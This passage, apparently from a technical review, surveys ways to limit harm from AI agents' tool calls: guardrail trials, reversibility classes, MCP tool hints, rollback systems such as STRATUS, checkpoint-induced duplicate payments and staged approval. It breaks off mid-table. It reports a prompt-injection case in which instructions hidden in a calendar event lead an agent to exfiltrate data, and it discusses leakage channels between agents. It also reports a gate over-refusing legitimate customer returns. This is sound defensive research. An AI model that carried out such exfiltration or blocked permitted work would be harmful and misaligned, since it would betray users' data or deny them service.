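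SafePred performed much less well in an outside test by Lin and colleagues. In their live test, the agent handled 20 of 48 unsafe cases safely with SafePred, compared with 9 when unguarded, but it completed only 35 of 52 harmless tasks, down from 49. On recorded runs from SafetyDrift, SafePred flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones. Each check took between 7 and 19 seconds. Lin and colleagues were promoting a competing system, and SafePred may have performed worse because it was built for computer screens and had to be adapted to other data. Their results therefore cast doubt on how well SafePred works in new settings but do not refute its original scores.

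A guardrail's effect also depends on how well the agent performs without it. On OS-Harm, GPT-4o failed 78% of its tasks, so feedback could correct many failures while putting few successes at risk. In the office workflows, the agents tested by Zhao and colleagues had completion scores above 80 without help, and blocking tended to lower those scores. A fairly successful agent can still gain when its failures are easy to correct, as on WASP. The unguarded agent failed 37% of those tasks, and SafePred turned at least nine in ten of those failures into successes, probably because ignoring a planted instruction is often enough to get back on track.

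The unfavourable studies also have limits. Zhao and colleagues used general language models as predictors in their guardrail trials, and did not test DreamGuard or VANGUARD, which their developers had trained specifically to recognize risk. Qian and colleagues measured success in games and robot tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues mainly measured wrong answers and unfinished tasks. These results show that access to forecasts, or a high accuracy score, is poor evidence that a guardrail will prevent harm, but they don't show that a trained guardrail with authority to block actions can't prevent it.

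A more convincing trial would use the operator's own tasks, include delayed and irreversible harm, and count the harmless work the guardrail stops. It would also compare the guardrail with a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. If the random gate scored about as well on safety, the forecasts would add little beyond making the agent do less.

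## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An operator doesn't need to predict an action's effects as accurately if someone can undo them. A gate can let reversible actions run even when forecasts are poor, and hold back only the rest. This requires labeling every tool call by whether its effects can be undone, and the hard part is deciding what the label should depend on.

### Why a yes-or-no label fails

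In planning theory, an action may be reversible in one state and irreversible in another. With real software, reversibility also depends on the call's arguments. A tool that runs any database query can read a table or delete it, and the query's first word isn't enough to tell whether it will change data. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may call a function that changes data. The AI system that helped them rate tools also mistakenly proposed rating a browser's search tool as harmless, because it missed an option for naming an output file.

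Whether an agent can undo an action also depends on its permissions. A service may keep deleted user accounts for a month, but the agent can't undo a deletion if only customer support can restore the account. The same action can also have different results depending on what was saved beforehand. Closing a browser tab, for example, may lose an hour's work if the page hasn't saved the user's draft. An agent can delete a public post, but people who have already read it still know what it said.

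The most widely shared labels for agent tools are nevertheless yes-or-no labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP, called a *server*, can attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, describes them as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server leaves it out |
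|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, instead of only adding to what exists | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

The default values for an unlabeled tool are set to the worst case, but the programs that run agents differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. No hint indicates whether a change can be undone. For example, deleting a volume is idempotent because a second call has nothing left to delete, but the first call may have destroyed the only copy of the data.

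A server can also give false hints, for example by labeling a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* therefore tells developers that their programs should never make decisions based on hints from untrusted servers. A program can use hints from a trusted server to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but a guarantee requires a firmer control, such as a sandbox or a block on network access.

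### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi replace the yes-or-no label with five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1, restorable | The responsible party can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
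| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act without authorization |

R1 depends on the three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. R3 also covers all changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects.

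If a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines the class. A rule can assign a lower class to particular arguments, but it should describe a narrow form known to be safe instead of merely checking that no dangerous word appears. A call the classifier doesn't recognize gets R4. A class is accurate only if the call does what the agent requested, so a faulty tool can do more damage than the class suggests.

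A company can lower a call's class to R1 by saving the earlier state first. It must declare what it will save, how it will restore that state and how long it will keep the copy. If the software can't confirm the save before the call, the call keeps its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks only the declaration and the confirmation, so the company must still make the backup and be able to restore it.

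Applied to the storage plan, the scheme gives these results:

| Step | Class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the volumes | R0 | Nothing in this plan |
| 2. Take a snapshot | R1 | R2 if the company counts the storage fee |
| 3. Delete the volume | R1, once the snapshot is complete | R2 if other programs need the volume's old identifier. R3 if only an administrator can rebuild it. R4 without a snapshot |
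| 4. Delete the snapshot | R4 | R1 while a retention rule lets the agent restore it. R3 if only an administrator can |
| 5. Email the owner | R4 | Possibly lower if the company treats its own staff as insiders |

Step 3 qualifies for R1 only because the company has promised to keep the snapshot for a stated period, and step 4 breaks that promise. A gate that checks plans against a list of such promises could block step 4 without any forecast or information about who uses the archive.

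Steps 4 and 5 have the same class, although one deletes the finance archive and the other emails a report of a saving. The classes don't measure severity, so an operator who relies on them alone will hold up harmless emails as much as disastrous deletions.

### How well the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi designed the classes, wrote the software and ran all the tests themselves. They also used AI to help draft a registry that labels 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. The registry places 62% of the tools in R0, 21% in R4 and the remaining 88 tools in the three classes between them.

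To compare these labels with MCP's hints, they translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The translation differed from the registry for 118 (about a quarter) of the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. Thirteen of these differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

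If a gate asks permission for every tool labelled R2 or higher, its decision on 61 tools depends on whether it uses the hints or the registry. Using the hints instead of the registry would let 20 tools run that the gate would otherwise stop, and would stop 41 that it would otherwise let run. Ten tools had read-only hints but are labelled irreversible in the registry. The registry's entries are drafts, so these disagreements identify tools to check but don't establish which label is right.

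Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and looser for six. Agreement varied widely by class:

| Registry class | Tools rated | Matching ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample deliberately included many tools from the small middle classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the overall match from 51% to about 74%. But the reviewer moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking, to a class that requires approval or a budget.

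Some of this disagreement comes from an unclear rule about incidental notifications, such as the automatic message a colleague receives when someone edits a shared document. The scheme ignores these notifications, but a reviewer who counts one as something an outsider has seen will choose a stricter class, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a tool and still label it differently.

### What happened when the researchers tried to undo actions

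Recovery tests avoid disputes about wording by carrying out an action and then trying to reverse it. In the file tests, an agent's tool edited a text file, and in some cases another person changed the file afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
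| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

All four test files gave the same result in each situation. When the software could not save a copy before the edit, the call went back to R4 and the gate withheld it.

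Tests with Git, a system that records versions of files, showed that one of the registry's labels needs a condition. The registry puts a *commit*, which records a set of changes, in R1 because a standard command undoes it. The command worked for ordinary commits. When a commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress, though a different recovery procedure might keep them. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

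A similar problem arose in SQLite, a small database system. An agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the tool's action deleted the table along with the row. This returned the database to its original state, so a test that only compares the restored state with the original would pass. A recovery test also has to check that other people's later work survives.

The software could undo a change to existing data only if it had saved the old value. The database's own rollback command could not reverse the update, which was final as soon as the tool returned. Instead, the software wrote the old value back if nobody had changed the same row since, and otherwise left the newer value in place.

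In the browser tests, Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab containing an unsaved draft, then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. No browser restored text from a rich editor, which allows formatting. When the page had saved every change locally, all three recovered the whole draft. Safari had to be operated differently from the others, so the browser alone may not explain the difference. Still, no single reversibility class fits "close tab" for every page.

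These tests used small, hand-picked examples, so they don't give a failure rate, and no two people changed anything at the same moment.

### Counting reversible tools

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes to help agents cope with users who change their minds halfway through a task: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They call an action "idempotent" if it changes nothing outside the agent, which is narrower than the meaning of the MCP hint of the same name.

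They summarize a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

If the storage agent has one tool for each of its five steps, the listing and snapshot-taking tools count towards the ratio, while the email and snapshot-deletion tools do not. The volume-deletion tool counts only while a snapshot exists, so the ratio is 60% with a snapshot and 40% without one. Zhai and colleagues, however, describe the ratio as fixed before the agent starts.

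They also claim that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs if its instructions change. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine harmless tools and one irreversible tool has a ratio of 90%, whether it uses the irreversible tool in every step or never. A developer could also raise the ratio by adding read-only tools, without making the agent any safer.

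Zhai and colleagues' method for handling a change of instructions does not depend on the ratio. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns to the point just before it, undoes or compensates for the steps after that point where possible, and plans again from there. They prove that this minimizes compensation and wasted work, assuming that going back further never reduces either one and that only compensable or irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions.

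In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, they compared this method with four alternatives. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
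| Know them from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Starting again discarded 14.6 times as many steps as returning to the earliest conflict, and the small difference in quality between the two could be due to chance. The tools were simulated and already labelled by class, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong. Even so, the gap between the last two rows suggests that asking the user an important question early helps more than a good method of backing out.

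### Searching for a way back

POLAR, the gate by Kang and colleagues, looks for a specific sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call. A person first writes down how each tool's changes can be reversed, and the program scores each entry:

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | w |
| The change is reversible under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
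| Another tool compensates at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the author's confidence in the entry, with a maximum of 1. A compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% scores 0.81. The program works backwards from the last proposed action and tries to find an undo for each action. It blocks the call if any step has no undo or scores below 0.80. The operator gets a readable explanation, but the program never runs the undo sequence it finds, so the sequence is untested.

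Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. In retail tasks, the score of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. With that model, POLAR blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods 253 times because they have effects outside the system, even though handling returns is part of a shop's work and the customer may have asked for one.

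The airline gains may come from refusing more changes rather than from finding ways to undo them. When Kang and colleagues removed every type of entry except exact reversals, the gate refused almost every change, because no airline tool had an exact reversal. The score of their main test model still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. These runs can't separate the two effects.

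### Undoable or limited in advance

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build reversibility into the *harness*, the program that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. Every kind of access has an *undo ceiling*, which is the most that the harness can promise to restore:

- Reading files is read-only.
- Editing the agent's own files is reversible, because the harness saves the old contents first.
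- Recording a commit on the agent's own branch is agent-reversible, which means that the harness can restore the agent's state but others may already have seen the change.
- Running arbitrary commands is irreversible.

Each kind of access limits how reversible a tool can be, and a tool that uses several kinds gets the lowest of their limits. The harness calculates this limit itself and won't start if a tool is declared more reversible than its access allows. For file edits, a formal proof shows that undo restores the old contents, assuming that Git's storage returns what it stored. The saved contents last only until Git clears out old data.

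By default, a tool that isn't reversible requires review unless a *capability token*, a software permit with a fixed scope, limits everything the tool can reach. An agent may therefore fetch a web page from an approved site or publish code to an approved location without review, although nobody can undo either action. Eisenach and colleagues call both reversible tools and tools limited by a token "tame". The safety of this exception depends on the scope chosen for the token. A token covering every snapshot in the company's account would let an agent delete the last copy of the archive without review.

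Eisenach and colleagues measured how much this restriction reduced an agent's success on 37 command-line tasks, using Claude Opus 5. With only the tools that run without review, the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 41.7% when it could also run arbitrary commands without review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off, but L3M's developers had not yet tuned their harness. The tests didn't measure how much harm the restriction prevented.

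In another test, a smaller model reviewed each command, and the agent could defend its choice or switch to a safer tool. The agent switched for about 6% of the reviewed commands, and 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. Review had no clear effect on the success rate but increased model calls by about 85%.

### Taps and clicks

Agents that operate a phone through its screen don't call tools with fixed names, so a label has to describe what a series of taps will do. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues developed a scheme for this in workshops with 12 specialists (*From Interaction to Impact*, 2024). Its ten categories include the effect on other people and whether the user can check that the action worked.

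Their reversibility category covers when an action can be undone as well as how much effort that takes. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, as when a messaging app lets the sender withdraw a message for two minutes. Others become harder to undo later, as when a customer can cancel an order before it ships but must return the goods afterwards. A separate category covers what the undo leaves behind, such as an editing history or a cancellation email.

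Zhang and colleagues then had trained annotators apply the scheme to recordings of phone use. The first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the overall level of impact. Apparently, people can agree that an action needs confirmation but disagree on how to undo it.

Language models also often got reversibility wrong. Five models from 2024 or earlier, given different kinds of instructions, chose the right reversibility label between 47% and 67% of the time. For overall impact, which had three levels, the best result was 58%, while always answering "moderate" would have scored about 49% on the same recordings. The models often erred on the side of caution. For example, GPT-4 judged that clearing a calculator's empty history had a significant impact. Newer models may do better, but when human annotators disagree this often, a model's score partly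 measures how well it guesses their conventions.

### When a sequence is less reversible than its steps

A sequence of actions can be easier to undo than one of its steps, for example when a snapshot makes a later deletion recoverable. It can also be harder to undo than any of its steps, as with the two deletions in the storage plan. Delays can also make a sequence harder to undo. If a message can be withdrawn for only two minutes, an agent that sends it and then works for ten minutes may lose the chance to withdraw it.

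Scoring a sequence by its weakest step can miss the combined effect of the steps if the program judges each one against the same starting state. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, POLAR checked proposed actions against the current state and did not fully simulate the state after each one. If an agent proposed deleting both copies of the same data, and POLAR's entries called each deletion reversible while the other copy exists, POLAR could approve both deletions and leave no copy.

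Actions can also combine to disclose private data. Reading a private file changes nothing, and sending a message may be harmless, but a message sent after reading the file can reveal the file's contents. Model Context Protocol describes a dangerous combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Researchers demonstrated it using a calendar server, a tool that could run code and instructions hidden in a calendar event. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no single server's labels can describe the risk of the whole session.

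A session-level rule keeps track of what has already happened. The guard by Waghmare and Sufi raises any call that could send data out to R4 once the session has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. To test it, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, and counted where each policy would have paused:

| Policy | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request, of 770 |
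|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than asking about every write, but it made nine more requests. It caught those 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can carry private data. If the policy treats web requests as ordinary reading, the number caught falls back to 18.

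Attacks succeeded in 47 of the recorded runs, but the perfect score covers only the 29 that Waghmare and Sufi could link to a particular action. Nobody reran the agents, so the replay can't show whether a person would have refused the request or what the agent would have done next. The guard would also have interrupted about 85% of the successful harmless runs at least once.

L3M can prevent some of these combinations instead of asking about them. When an agent runs a series of steps in *containers* (isolated environments for running programs), a step that can see private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step. For research that needs both private data and the web, Eisenach and colleagues suggest two agents that communicate only by messages. One can read the private data but has no network access, while the other can search the web but can't read the data.

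If each message has a fixed length of k bytes, it can carry at most 8k bits of private information to the agent with web access, however many pages that agent visits. This assumes that nothing leaks in other ways, such as through the timing or number of messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit. Even a small leak can be serious, because a 16-byte message can hold a complete 128-bit encryption key.

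A session rule also has to track data that remains after the session ends. An agent could copy a key into an ordinary file today, and another agent could publish that file tomorrow without opening the original. A guard that starts each session with an empty record would have no record of a private read when the file was published. The replay started every run with an empty record, so it couldn't test this case.

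## Experiments with emulators, dry runs and rollback

A forecast or a label can be wrong, so an operator may want to try out a plan before it touches anything important. The three main ways are to use a language model that imitates the tools, a preview mode built into the software, or a copy of the real system. Each is closer to real use than the one before, but none fully reproduces the people and outside services that a plan affects. Researchers have therefore built systems that let an agent act for real and undo its work if it fails.

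### Imitating the tools

When an agent calls an emulated tool, a language model writes a plausible response and nothing happens in the outside world. Ruan and others introduced one such emulator, ToolEmu, in 2024. Kang and colleagues describe it as emulating tool calls in a sandbox before deployment.

An emulator lets researchers test an agent on a payment system without connecting it to a bank. But when the agent makes a harmful mistake, someone has to judge whether the real tool would have responded as the emulator did. Like any language model that predicts tool responses, an emulator also has to guess facts it can't look up, such as whether the finance archive has a second snapshot. Emulation is therefore better for finding the kinds of mistakes an agent makes than for approving a particular plan. World models such as Qwen-AgentWorld, which are trained on recorded tool responses, have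 since made emulation more accurate.

### Previewing a change

A *dry run* makes the real software process a command without keeping the result. Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running programs across many machines, has this option for many commands. Administrators tell Kubernetes what should be running and it adjusts the system to match, so a dry run can show what a command would add, change or remove. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives this output to an agent that repairs cloud services. The agent can then run the command, change it or cancel it.

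A preview uses the system's actual settings, so it can catch errors that an emulator would miss. How much it catches depends on the software. The dry run for deleting an AWS volume, for example, checks only permissions.

Previewing steps one at a time can also hide their combined effect. In the storage plan, a dry run of either deletion would show that the other copy still exists, because dry runs change nothing. A tool that lists all the planned changes together would show the reviewer both deletions, but the reviewer would still have to notice that they remove the only two copies of the data.

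The state may also change between the preview and the execution. If the owner approves the deletion on Monday because a second snapshot exists, and a colleague removes that snapshot on Tuesday, the approval no longer makes sense on Wednesday. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a proposed remedy in which the system rechecks the conditions behind an approval just before execution and blocks the action if they no longer hold. This works only if someone has recorded which conditions mattered.

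A preview of settings also doesn't show whether a service will work for its users. In one STRATUS test problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed.

### Running the plan in a copy

A copied environment can reveal this kind of failure because the programs in it actually run. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how E2B, a service that provides isolated machines for agents, makes such copies. E2B briefly pauses a machine and saves its files, memory and running programs. A developer can then start several new machines from that saved state and try a different plan in each without changing the original. Two newer systems, CRAB and DeltaBox, make saving and restoring whole environments more efficient. DeltaBox's developers advertise doing this in milliseconds.

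Copying the machine doesn't copy the outside services the agent can reach, though. The blogger miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that an agent in a container can still send real emails if it has access to a mail account. If the storage agent rehearsed its plan in a copied machine with its usual AWS credentials, it would delete the real archive. A safe rehearsal would need a separate test account with copies of the volumes and snapshots.

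Replacing the credentials makes the rehearsal safe but less realistic. An agent with full control of a test account may complete a plan that would stop halfway in production, where the agent lacks one permission. Outside services need substitutes too, and these may be no more accurate than an emulator. Timing and load are also hard to copy. A rehearsal that takes an hour won't include the accountant's quarterly visit, and a service that works in an idle copy may fail when thousands of customers use it.

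| Rehearsal | What is real | Result for the storage plan | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | The agent's decisions | Depends on the snapshots that the emulator makes up | The actual account and the tools' real behaviour |
| Preview | The software and its current settings | Each deletion looks valid by itself | Later effects, combined steps and changes before execution |
| Copy | The software, running on copied data | A search after step 4 finds no archive | Live users, outside services, production timing and permissions |

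The last result also depends on someone searching for the archive, because the bill goes down in the copy too. Zhao and colleagues supplied an agent with real outcomes from a copy and found that even accurate results don't always help.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases have long used *transactions* to deal with plans that fail halfway. A transaction is a group of steps that takes effect as a whole or not at all. If every step succeeds, the database *commits* the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. If a step fails, the database *aborts* the transaction and discards the changes.

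This works when one system controls all the data. An agent that arranges a training day deals with several businesses, and none of them will keep its part provisional until the others have finished. A *saga* is designed for such cases. Each step takes effect immediately, but has a compensating step that offsets it if a later one fails. Kang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. For the training day, the saga might look like this:

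| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a room | Cancel the reservation |
| 2. Buy a train ticket for the trainer | Return the ticket for a refund, minus a $20 fee |
| 3. Pay the trainer's deposit | Request repayment |
| 4. Order lunch | Cancel the order |
| 5. Email the staff | Send a correction |

Suppose the bank rejects the payment at step 3. Steps 4 and 5 never run, so they need no compensation. The agent returns the ticket and then cancels the room, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The company has lost $20, and another customer may have been turned away while the room was reserved.

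A lost connection during step 3 is harder to handle because the agent doesn't know whether the trainer received the money. It has to check the payment first and request repayment if the transfer went through. In Miclchen's description of a saga, a failure at step 3 is followed by compensating steps 1 through 3, which is right if the failed step may have had some effect. A compensating step can also fail, for example if the trainer refuses to return the deposit.

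The order of the steps affects how much damage a failure can do. The email comes last, after every other step has succeeded, because a correction can't make people forget it.

SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng published in 2025, applies this pattern to plans made by several language model agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it creates the compensating steps along with the plan and runs them in reverse order after a failure. miclchen adds that it also uses separate agents to check the work, but that it doesn't guarantee that agents working at the same time get the same result as if they had taken turns. Ding and colleagues criticize it for assuming that every step has a compensating step and that the original state can be reconstructed.

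Kang and colleagues adapted SagaLLM's list of compensating steps for their own customer-service tests. The average task score was higher than with no safety check in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business, and lower in the other 11. As with POLAR, their own gate, the four weaker models improved on airline tasks and the two strongest did worse. GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.211. The adaptation is not a faithful copy of SagaLLM, so these scores are weak evidence of how well SagaLLM itself recovers from failures.

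Another option is to delay effects that no later action can compensate for. Miclchen proposes turning emails into drafts and deletions into moves to a trash folder until someone has reviewed them. But if the agent believes that a draft has already gone out, it may send a second email that refers to the first, which the recipient hasn't received. The agent therefore needs to know which of its actions are still pending.

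### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

STRATUS applies transactions to repairing cloud services, where a mistaken repair can make an outage worse. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it and a fourth undoes unsuccessful fixes. The agents that can change the system must work one at a time.

The system measures how bad the situation is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

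Before each attempted fix, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again, treating a complete crash as infinitely severe. If severity has not increased, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen, Pan and colleagues call this rule *Transactional No-Regression*.

Severity may rise during an attempt. In one example, the agent shuts down a service to upgrade it, which raises severity from 15 to 22, and then restarts it, which lowers severity to 11. The system keeps the changes because severity ended below its starting value of 15. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version and severity reaches 30, so the system undoes all the changes, which returns severity to 15.

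STRATUS undoes an attempt using a *stack*, a list from which a program always removes the newest entry first. Each entry contains an action and the earlier state of whatever it changed. If the agent deletes a component and then changes a service's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second change, then the first, and then restores the component. Undoing actions this way leaves unrelated parts of the system unchanged.

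STRATUS refuses actions that can't be undone or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that combine several operations, because there are too many possible combinations to check. For the storage agent, moving the archive to a backup would protect the data but save little money, because the company would still pay to store the backup.

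Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after an attempt than it was at the start. An attempt is kept only if it doesn't raise severity, and undoing any other attempt restores the earlier value. The proof assumes that undo is exact and that nothing else changes the system in the meantime. It also treats changes during an attempt as hidden, but customers would notice the temporary rise to 22. The severity measure also has to include the harm in question. Deleting the finance archive would trigger no alert, break no service agreement and leave every machine healthy, so the severity rule alone would let the deletion stand.

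Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. To find out how much undoing mattered, they also tested a version that tried again without undoing its failed attempts, and one that tried only once. All the agents in this table ran on GPT-4o:

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
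| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, the full system solved nine problems, compared with three when it retried without undo. Failed repairs apparently left behind changes that made the next attempt harder. On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. Restarting the affected components cleared the fault in eight of the ITBench problems, so an agent could succeed by restarting components one after another. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work for faults that survive a restart.

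The AIOpsLab result comes from a small test and from the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output. At the other four, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the problems, still more than either reduced version did. It took about 14 minutes and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with about four minutes and $0.21 for the best competing agent. The tests counted solved problems, so they are evidence that undo helps solve more of them, but they don't measure how much damage from failed repairs it prevents. Chen, Pan and colleagues say that perfect undo remains difficult when an action affects an application's internal data or an outside service.

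### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save *checkpoints*, which are copies of an agent's progress that let it continue after a crash. Wu and colleagues found that these checkpoints cover very different things:

| System | What it restores |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | The conversation, intermediate results and pending steps |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation |
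| Cline | Project files, the task history or both |
| E2B | The files, memory and running programs of an isolated machine |

Even a system that restores everything it saved may leave out something important. By default, Hermes doesn't save files larger than 10 megabytes, so it might not be able to restore a large archive. None of these systems can recall an email or a payment, because a checkpoint doesn't include the recipient's mailbox or the bank's records.

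Restoring a checkpoint may return the agent to an old record of its progress while leaving the outside world in its current state. If the checkpoint dates from just before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. Banks and other services usually guard against repeated requests by giving each request a unique reference number and carrying it out only once, even if the same number arrives twice.

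This protection works for ordinary programs that send exactly the same request again, but a language model may write a slightly different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen even with the model's randomness set to zero, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. If the agent generates a new reference number, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

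They tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code, running on the language model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore led to a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test is small and uses a situation chosen to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. But users of real systems have reported similar failures. Zheng and colleagues collected reports about 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

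Restoring an earlier checkpoint can also give an agent back a one-time approval it has already used, with no record of having used it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the restored approvals, while one that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted them a second time.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible calls that survives a restore. A language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent is repeating an earlier payment, ACRFence returns the original response without paying again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built the system, and they warn that the language model could make mistakes when comparing calls.

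Restoring only some parts of an agent can cause errors even when no payment is involved. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malicious code from a project and then runs a scan, which finds nothing. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the record of the scan, the agent may release the infected version as safe. The scan result is genuine, but it applies to the cleaned files rather than the restored ones. In the storage case, a "snapshot verified" record could similarly remain after the snapshot is gone, and the agent might then delete the volume.

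To see how common such problems are, Wu and colleagues replayed 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in total. They report that recovery failures were common in all five, although the type of failure depended on what each system restored. A restored agent should therefore recheck files, permissions and outside records before relying on anything it established earlier.

### How often research includes rollback

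Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27 (about 6%), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

These figures describe research on agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier interactions, not all agents in use. The survey covers work from January 2023 to June 2026, plus some older foundational papers. It includes systems that keep such information, but also benchmarks, other surveys and studies of failures, many of which had no reason to include rollback. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't underestimate its share by looking mainly at other subjects. They could still have missed relevant systems, and STRATUS is not among their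 references.

The count of 27 works with rollback is also uncertain. A second person labeled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels. At least one of the two labelers found rollback in 19 works, but both found it in only 11. The total of 27 also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for an unfinished plan, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues note that undoing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests, although it is the ability an operator needs after a mistaken payment or deletion.

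Most evidence for rollback also comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rollback among the practices for making agents reliable. It found that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It identified only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate cloud systems.

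## Staged approval and studies of the people who give it

Rollback can't undo a sent email or a payment, so many operators have a person approve such steps before the agent takes them. Approval prevents harm only if the agent asks before the step becomes irreversible and the reviewer recognizes a bad request. In studies run under very different conditions, reviewers caught between one in seven and three in four dangerous requests.

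### Four ways to stage an approval

An operator can require approval for the whole plan, for every step or only for high-risk steps. Alternatively, the agent can do a small part of the work before someone decides about the rest.

| Form | In the storage plan | Main weakness |
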